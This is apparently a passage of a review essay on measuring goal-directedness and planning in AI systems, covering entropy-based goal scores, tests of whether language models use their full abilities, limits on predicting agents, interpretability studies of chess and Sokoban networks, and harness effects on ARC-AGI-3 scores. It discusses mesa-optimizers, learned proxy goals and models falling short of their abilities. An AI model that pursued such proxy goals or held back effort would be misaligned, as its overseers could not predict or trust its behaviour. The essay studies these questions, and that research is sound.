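A related difficulty arises if the devices include every possible computer program, weighted by length as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Every agent then has a counterpart among the devices, a program that contains the agent's goal and a general-purpose planner. This program is longer than the description of the agent only by the length of the planner, so no amount of behaviour could favour "agent" by more than a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for the time they take to run. They accept that the answer depends on the observer, and their subtitle calls the definition relative. The triangle had no goal or rule of its own in any case, because the experimenters chose its moves, so the probabilities can only show which description fits its path.

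### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how far a particular goal predicts behaviour instead of sorting systems into two classes. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The calculation has four steps:

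1. Propose a goal. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.
2. For each success rate the mouse could have, take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does.
3. Find the policy among these that best predicts the mouse, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves. It is the one that succeeds four times in five, and its average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50.
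4. Subtract the average for a coin toss, which is ln 0.5, or −0.69.

The mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit, because the best policy predicts it with certainty. Predictability alone is not enough for a high score. A mouse that always turns left is just as predictable, but it scores zero for this goal because it finds the cheese only half the time, so no policy in the set predicts it better than a coin toss.

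A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and they mention that the score for failure could be given a minus sign. Without the sign, the score alone can't show whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

A goal always scores zero if the system can't influence it. If the mouse gets the cheese wherever it goes, all its policies do equally well, so the most random of them is the coin toss itself and the measure has nothing to compare it with. The score also doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, a requirement that MacDermott, writing as mattmacdermott, set in 2023 for measures of optimization.

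MacDermott and colleagues rule out the trivial goals that troubled Taylor and Roko by restricting what a goal may be about. Any system that never acts at random is as goal-directed as possible towards performing exactly the actions it performs, so they score goals about other things, such as where the cheese ends up. They think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little. The restriction works, but somebody has to choose the variables, and a system that pursues something nobody thought to include may get a misleadingly low score.

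If an agent's goal is unknown, researchers can search for the goal that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested both the known-goal and unknown-goal versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, and on three moves in ten, wind blows it one square closer to the cliff. ItScores +10 for reaching the far corner, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

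In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues took an agent that moved well and made a growing share of its moves random. With a tenth of the moves random, it scored 2.4 for the true goal and 26.1 for the best goal that a small neural network could find. With half of them random, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with nine tenths random, both were close to zero. In the other experiment, the agent always played optimally, but the goal grew from one square to four in each direction along the edge. Its score for the true goal was 37.8 with one square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The researchers describe this as a decline, although the score rose at the last step. They explain that when more policies do well at a goal, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to achieve it.

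The score for the best goal the network could find stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it cared only about those. An observer who didn't know the true goal would have inferred a narrower one. With a single goal square, the network's best goal scored 34.3 on average, less than the true goal, because the search isn't guaranteed to find the goal that predicts best.

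### Abilities that a model doesn't use

Suppose that the mouse with a success rate of 0.8 has a poor sense of direction, and 0.8 is the best it can do. One may want to say that it is trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal, and they measure it by comparing a system with what it could have achieved:

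goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result with its abilities − random result)

Suppose a mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.8. If it can't do better than that, it scores (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5), or 1. If it could have found the cheese every time, it scores (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. The behaviour is identical in both cases, so watching the mouse in the corridor isn't enough to determine its score. Experimenters have to test its sense of direction separately.

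Everitt and colleagues did this for language models with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10 per cent. Averaging 25 readings would cut the typical error to 2 per cent. To find out how well a model can measure, they gave it a single block and asked only for the height. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully when building as when only measuring.

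Another task gives the model the heights of the blocks and asks for two towers as equal in height as possible, which requires thinking of many arrangements and comparing them. A third task also requires the model to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. A fourth combines the other three. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

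Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Both seemed to fall slightly short on the first and fourth tasks, but the shortfalls were too small to be certain. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take several readings, and went ahead without them. Its readings for two of the blocks were 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, which differ by far less than the likely error.

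The results also distinguish goal-directedness from success. No model was perfect at building equal towers amid the interruptions, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did nearly as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost flawlessly as a separate task, but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but did not close the gap between its performance and its abilities.

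This is good evidence that these models didn't fully use their abilities, but weaker evidence that they lacked goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would give a model a reason not to measure a block 25 times. A model that scores low on the goal in the instructions might therefore score high on the goal of finishing quickly. They also left out runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around a hundred, and some of those may have been the least goal-directed of all. Later models have replaced all eight, so the method is likely to stay useful longer than the ranking.

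### The missing cheese and the second mouse

The philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that such scores measure a property of the system. In one of their cases, the mouse is looking for cheese that isn't there. Every route is equally good, so nobody can tell searching from wandering. They also argue that the definition would count any agent as directed towards anything it can't influence.

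They acknowledge in a footnote that the formula itself gives the mouse a score of zero, but reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret a score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and it is reasonable to find no such evidence when a mouse is in an empty maze. The case shows that the score can miss a goal the mouse has, much like Taylor's example of the missing keys. An experimenter can usually avoid this problem by putting cheese in the maze, or by scoring a different outcome, such as whether the mouse has looked in every corner.

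Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory handle it by allowing for the stone's lack of ability. But the formula doesn't work here, because the stone's actual, best and random results are all the same, which means dividing zero by zero.

Their objection about the granularity of goals is more fundamental. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, any food, or only to keep the cheese from other mice. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. An experimenter can distinguish between any two of these goals, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but every test leaves other goals that would have led to the same behaviour. This problem arose in CliffWorld, where the best-fitting goal covered only the nearest squares.

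Even so, the objection doesn't mean that every goal explains the behaviour equally well. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is not trying to avoid it, and a finer description won't change that. Because of granularity, observers can only narrow the possible goals to a family that fits what they have seen. Whether that is enough depends on what they want to know. Someone worried about a particular danger can at least try to distinguish experimentally between the goals that differ on it.

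Rajcic and Søgaard's last main case adds a second mouse. MacDermott and colleagues' model has one agent making decisions in an environment that doesn't make any. If two mice are racing for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to judge whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the work they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

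This is a serious practical problem for software agents that deal with people and with each other. It seems less serious as an argument against measurement, because a quantity can be hard to compute without being subjective. If the other mouse's habits are steady enough to record, an observer scoring one mouse can treat the other as part of the environment instead of solving the game for both. When both mice keep adapting to each other, that simplification fails, and the score may then be wrong or require too much computation.

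Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They would rather put agents into realistic simulations and watch how they behave, without first deciding what their goals are. Other researchers accept much of this conclusion. Orseau and colleagues call their probabilities subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on the chosen variables. But a measurement can depend on a choice and still be objective once that choice is made. A car's speed, for example, depends on whether it is measured from the road or from another car. Similarly, two observers who agree on the mouse's options, the outcomes and the goal will both get 0.19. They can't claim to have found the mouse's one true goal, but they can still predict where it will go.

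### When a known goal isn't enough

Prediction also has limits. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an AI's behaviour in a new environment, under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the AI always chooses what it expects to work best, that the observer knows its goal, and that the AI's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct wherever the observer has watched it.

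In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Two in five patients have good blood pressure. B works for all of them and A for half, while each works for a third of the other patients, so the AI prescribes B. The AI then moves to a clinic where everyone takes a second drug that corrects blood pressure, and it seems obvious that B will be even better there.

But nobody has seen how the treatments work on patients whose blood pressure a drug has corrected, and these patients may respond differently from those whose pressure was good to begin with. The records cover only the two in five who would have had good pressure anyway. Depending on how the rest respond, B could work for 40 to 100 per cent of patients in the new clinic, and A for 20 to 80 per cent. The AI has beliefs about this, but the observer can't infer them from its past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues construct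 two sets of beliefs that fit everything the observer has seen. In one, B works for 80 per cent and A for 20. In the other, A works for 80 per cent and B for 40, so the AI will switch to A.

They prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. This is easier if the new conditions were common in the old environment. If nine in ten patients had had good blood pressure, with the same response to treatment, B would work for at least 90 per cent of patients in the new clinic and A for at most 55 per cent, so the observer could be certain that the AI won't prescribe A. Watching the AI in several environments also makes it easier to rule out choices. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any choice.

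The limits are wider if the AI has learned a goal that only correlates with the intended one, like the network that learned to seek red things. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer who knows how closely the two goals agree can still predict a little about what the AI will do in the new clinic, but that no prediction is possible without some knowledge of how the goals are related.

This result is a bigger problem for the intentional stance than the missing cheese or the second mouse, because it holds even when the observer knows the goal. Dennett's method requires beliefs as well as desires, and different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour until conditions change. An observer could choose the simplest set of beliefs that fits the behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues' weighting by program length would suggest, and would often predict correctly. But those predictions would assume that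 the AI's beliefs are simple, which the behaviour doesn't establish.

The theorems don't rule out further tests. A hospital could give the second drug to a few patients under supervision and see what the AI prescribes. But researchers can't run such a test when the new conditions are too dangerous to stage or nobody has thought of them. MacDermott and colleagues expected that understanding a network's internal algorithm might help in these cases. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a model's behaviour in a grid world and also examines its internal activations.

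## Experiments that look inside trained networks

It may be impossible to tell from a network's behavior alone whether it plans or has learned good habits. Researchers with a copy of the network can also record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and change them to see whether the output changes. Much of the evidence about search and planning inside networks comes from games, because researchers can work out the best plan independently and then look for it in the network.

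### Two chess networks

Deep Blue and most of its successors choose moves by searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could play without searching in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second judging each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. Their program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without working through any replies.

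The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero solved using search (95.6%). Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have solved most of them from memory. Stockfish did better, solving 99.8% of the puzzles and reaching a rating of 2713 against other programs, compared with the network's 2299.

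This network chooses moves nearly as well as programs that search, but its internal process is harder to classify. Comparing about thirty legal moves is a very small search, like the tabular learner's comparison of the entries in a row. When Ruoss and colleagues write that the program uses no explicit search, they are describing the software around the network, which leaves open what the network itself computes.

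Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this for a similar network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They took Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a search, and removed the search. The remaining policy network takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move after one pass through 15 layers. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, a Leela policy network without search was rated 2292 and their own network 2299.

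Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook move before it has chosen the knight move. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could look for the rook move in the activations for h4.

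The researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network hardly reacted. Then they copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network while it processed the original. If this made the correct move much less probable, that square had been carrying information the network needed. Copying the activations for the square where the rook would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the knight's destination, the equivalent drop was only from 50% to about 37%.

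Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information out of a network's activations, to predict where the player's move after the opponent's reply would land. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters was right only 15% of the time, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

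This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in difficult positions that Jenner and colleagues had selected. They followed a single line of play in each position and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which it would have to do to meet the definition of an optimizer as an internal search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly from position to position.

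Jenner and colleagues point out that the two networks in the 2024 results are alike in design and strength, so the one trained on Stockfish's estimates may have learned to look ahead too. The results should therefore not be cited as a contrast between playing well with and without looking ahead. Others have continued to build such networks. The goal in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) is playing strength rather than imitation of a searching engine, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses the newer Stockfish 17 as the teacher.

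### Correct moves that the network discards

A network can look ahead and find a winning move without playing it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, returned to Leela's policy network and read off the move it would have played if each layer in turn had been the last to contribute. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the readout from an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the full network played a different one.

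The earlier tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line, and interfering with those representations still made the winning move less probable. Sandmann and colleagues think that the last layers override this calculation in favour of safe play. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3%. In 97% of cases, the network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, was higher after the winning move than after the move the network played.

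To test the explanation, the researchers changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This evidence is slightly weakened by the fact that bold moves tend to be correct in chess puzzles. In a general set of puzzles, the same change also led the network to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had got right. But it solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, so their solutions do seem to have been unusually easy to recover.

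Leela's developers train the policy network to predict which moves a search will examine most. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its effort to the correct move, so the training objective does not explain the network's mistakes. The network had probably learned to favor cautious moves, which suited its training games but were wrong in these positions.

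Hubinger and colleagues expected a searching network's behaviour to follow the objective it searches with. Here, assuming that the look-ahead determined the move would have led to wrong predictions for more than a quarter of the positions in the two sets. Knowing about the look-ahead was still useful because it showed that the network could find these moves, which nobody could have learned from the moves it played. But predicting the moves also requires knowing what the rest of the network does with the look-ahead's result.

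### Finding and changing plans in Sokoban

In the computer game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Several groups have studied a type of network that learns the game by trial and error, with no built-in search or model of how moves change the board. The network behaves as though it plans. For example, it solves more levels if researchers make it stand still for a few turns at the start.

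Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for the agent's plans. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where. Each probe used only 32 numbers per square from the network's internal activations. These probes did far better than similar ones that used the board itself, which suggests that the network had already computed most of what the predictions required. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and some changed course after running into an obstacle.

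A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The probe may be picking up a by-product of the network's decisions, much as a car's fuel gauge is a good guide to how far the car has gone since it was last filled but doesn't make the car move. To find out whether the network relies on that information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the network behaves differently.

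Bush and colleagues did this in 400 levels that had a short and a long solution. The two solutions differed in the agent's own route in half the levels, and in the route of one box in the other half. The agent normally chose the short solution. The researchers used the probes to choose numbers to add to the activations, so that the squares on the short route would read as "never" and the first square of the long route would point the right way. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random numbers of about the same size.

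| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe's numbers | Agent's own route: random numbers | Box's route: probe's numbers | Box's route: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random numbers often worked too, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it, but their success varied widely between sets. The probe's numbers worked much more often at every layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on these plans.

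In an earlier study of the same type of network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level. The network uses the extra steps to compute a longer and better plan, though anyone who only watched its moves would think it was dithering. Each step slightly reduces its reward, but training encourages the pacing because it more than makes up for this later in the level.

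Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out how the network makes its plans. They inspected and sorted its 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square usually means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%.

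The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks a first step next to each box and each target.
2. Fixed patterns of parameters extend the marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can take its place.
4. Where two routes for a box compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

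Changing the path channels directly also worked better than using probes. Taufeeque and colleagues got the agent to take a different action 86.3% of the time by changing the channels for box movements, against 82.5% with a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, so a probe can predict well and still partly misidentify where the plan is.

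Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, an optimizer that training has produced inside a network. It generates routes, compares them and keeps the stronger, so the "search" half of the definition fits well. Whether it explicitly represents an objective is more debatable. The numbers in the path channels work somewhat like a score, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But the reward used in training subtracts 0.1 for every step, and the path channels do not count steps. The agent tends to take shorter routes only because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

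An observer who had read only the score would therefore have expected the agent to be indifferent between a short route and a long one. Predicting what it does also requires knowing how the search runs. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to get the agent, which had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, to solve a level of 40 by 40. They did so by making the route-extending parameters 1.4 times as large.

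### A language model in a maze

Language models are much harder to study than a network that plays only one game, but there is some evidence that they plan too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, published in 2026, cites several studies in which models settled on later words before producing the ones in between. The paper itself studies GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers gave the model a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

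They first tested the model's behaviour by comparing each move with the best moves available. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Walls had a larger effect than size, lowering the figure from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, had no significant effect, so the model was not just following habits such as moving right.

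Then they added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Other grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model has learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. That seems plausible, but we cannot tell from the moves alone whether the model was treating the key as a goal or had misjudged what it was for.

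Next, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. A probe that could combine activations in complex ways correctly identified up to 75.7% of squares. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of them, identified 39.1% on grids of the same size. Using only the linear probe, the researchers might have concluded that the model had hardly any map, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that information is missing. The reconstructed maps were blurred and showed walls poorly, but they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

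These maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed map. The researchers infer that in many of these cases the model was pursuing the goal with a faulty picture of the grid. Taylor's man looking for his keys also acts on a false belief, but here the researchers tried to read the belief directly.

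The inference is reasonable, but the figure is hard to interpret alone. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some wrong moves would look right on almost any inaccurate map. Across all moves, 82.5% were optimal on the reconstructed maps and about 87% on the real grids, so the real grids predicted the model's moves better. The researchers got higher figures by allowing for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

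GPT-OSS-20B writes out a chain of reasoning before each move, and the researchers compared its activations before and after this reasoning. The accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%, while a probe for the model's plan improved at predicting the next move, from 41.5% to 66.5%. The probe predicted sequences of five or more moves better from the activations before the reasoning, but even then it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because a route across a grid often repeats the same move.

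The researchers conclude that reasoning shifts what the model represents away from the layout of the grid and towards the next action. A more cautious reading is that the layout became harder to find where they looked. Their probes read activations at only three formatting markers just before and just after the reasoning, and a transformer can still use what it computed at earlier positions.

They also tried to change the model's moves by copying in activations from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. Altering a single layer at the formatting markers had no effect. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, either in the text of the grid or just before the answer. This result is much weaker than those from Sokoban. The probes can decode a rough map and the beginnings of a plan, but they do not show that the model uses them in that form, and the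 researchers acknowledge that they have not established a causal link.

They conclude more broadly that behaviour alone is not enough to determine whether a system is goal-directed. A model that takes a wrong turn may lack the goal, the ability or an accurate map, and its path can be the same in each case. This argument seems right, and it doesn't depend on how well these probes worked. But their experiment supports examining a model's internals in addition to its behaviour, because they could only judge the decoded maps and plans by comparing them with the grid and the model's moves.

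### A classifier for goal-directedness

Instead of looking for a particular plan, one might try to detect from a network's activations whether it is goal-directed at all. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from a definition that compares two ways of producing a policy. One is to choose an action at random for each situation. The other is to attach random rewards to a few situations and find a policy that is nearly the best for collecting them. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to have produced it:

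goal-directedness = P(policy | produced for rewards) ÷ P(policy | produced at random)

If both methods are equally likely beforehand, a classifier can estimate this ratio. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy was produced for rewards, the policy scores 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. Xu and Rivera put rewards in only a few places so that an agent has to consider distant consequences, since it could collect frequent rewards one step at a time.

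The experiment used 10,000 tiny artificial worlds, each with ten situations and four possible actions. In every situation, at least one action left the situation unchanged. The most useful clue to whether a policy was random or produced for rewards was how often it chose such actions. Random policies chose them more often.

For language models, the researchers needed a substitute for rewards. They trained versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematical problems, correcting some on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on only one random token in each text. A classifier trained on the models' activations could distinguish the two kinds. It also worked on models trained on a different set of problems, and it placed models corrected on ten tokens between the other two groups.

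So the classifier had learned something that carried over to new data, but it may not have been goal-directedness. A model corrected on one random token per text gets much less feedback than one corrected on every token, and the classifier could be detecting that difference. It is also unclear why sparse correction would give a model more distant goals. Xu and Rivera compare the two kinds of training to sparse and frequent rewards, and call their evidence preliminary.

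Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach, partly because networks can implement the same goal in very different ways. A classifier that has learned to recognize the pursuit of cheese in one network may be useless on another. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's parameters. The classifiers did no better than chance.

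Xu and Rivera's method reads activations, not raw parameters, so this experiment does not really test it. The tasks also consisted of separating two groups of data points, which is hardly a goal in the sense that a mouse has one. Networks don't always differ as much as the objection suggests. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of path channels and route-extending parameters in four more independently trained Sokoban networks. But those networks shared a design and a game, so the objection still counts against a classifier meant to work on any AI.

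Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal need not be fully inside the system that has it. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all, so a probe for "cheese" would fail even though the mouse reliably finds cheese. But for predicting what the mouse will do somewhere new, it is more useful to discover "yellow", as it would be to discover "red" in the network trained on red doors. A probe could reveal this before the mouse was tested with other yellow objects, but only if someone had trained the probe to detect yellow.

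## What systems in use show about ability and effect

The chess and Sokoban networks played small games in laboratories, but people mostly use AI models inside a software harness. Other people or programs usually handle a model's output before it changes anything. Judging what such a model achieved therefore requires deciding what counts as part of the system.

### One model with two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, tests AI models on turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation defines intelligence as efficiency, as Chollet had in 2019, and measures it by counting actions. The foundation squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so if a typical successful human player needs 10 actions for a level and an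 AI needs 20, the AI gets a quarter of the marks. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was doing far better, though how much better depended on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

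| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize's testing policy uses a single run for each score, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gap between the columns is much larger than that. OpenAI had already found a similar gap with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation, because Astra still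 gained more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to none, when it should have had little private reasoning to preserve.

A definition by effects scores the model and harness together, because the game changes only when the model chooses a move and the harness passes it on. Apart from the easy first levels, the foundation aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. If random play is the baseline, solving a level that meets this standard counts as more than 13 bits of optimization whichever harness the model uses, but this figure doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the model and how much to the harness.

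If capability is defined by quality of choice, the answer depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent includes the harness, the foundation tested two agents, and one chose better than the other. If the agent is only the model, the harness is part of its environment, and under the Standard harness the agent keeps losing its earlier reasoning. A chess player who remembered only her notes between moves would also play worse, even if each move were the best she could find with what she had. The human players in the foundation's tests kept their memories. But deciding what to write down is also a skill, and the foundation believes that a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

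The foundation originally refused to use harnesses for its official scores because their designers could build in strategies for the games. In one early test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0% either way. The designers may have done some of the selecting in the first game, as the programmer did for the chess computer by specifying all the good moves. OpenAI's memory features are different because the company uses them in its ordinary products and they preserve what the model itself has worked out. So the 99.9% seems to be good evidence of what Astra can do in games like these, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

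The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. The article is right that many reports, including The Next Web's own, had wrongly compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. But the 62.7% also belongs to an assembled system, though a more basic one. The boundary between a model and the software around it also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outside software first applied to a model and which later became part of the models themselves. A definition by effects can ignore such a change, but anyone who credits the model alone will say that it became more intelligent when engineers moved the feature into it.

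Neither score shows whether the network searches. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run code, and wrote search programs and planners for particular games, including one for solving mazes. Anybody can read those programs, so the model and its tools together probably meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. But that search happens in the programs, and the network may have written them without doing any search itself.

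### More code, but few more releases

Unlike a good move in one of these games, which takes effect at once, good code changes little until somebody releases it and somebody else uses it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with records of their use of AI tools. It uses a matched event study, which compares people who start using something with similar people who haven't, and looks at how the two groups change from that point on.

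This is close to setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only one of them, so the baseline is observed rather than guessed. But developers usually choose when to start using a tool. If they tend to start before a busy period, matching them on past work may not remove the difference, in which case the effect of the busy period will be attributed to the tool.

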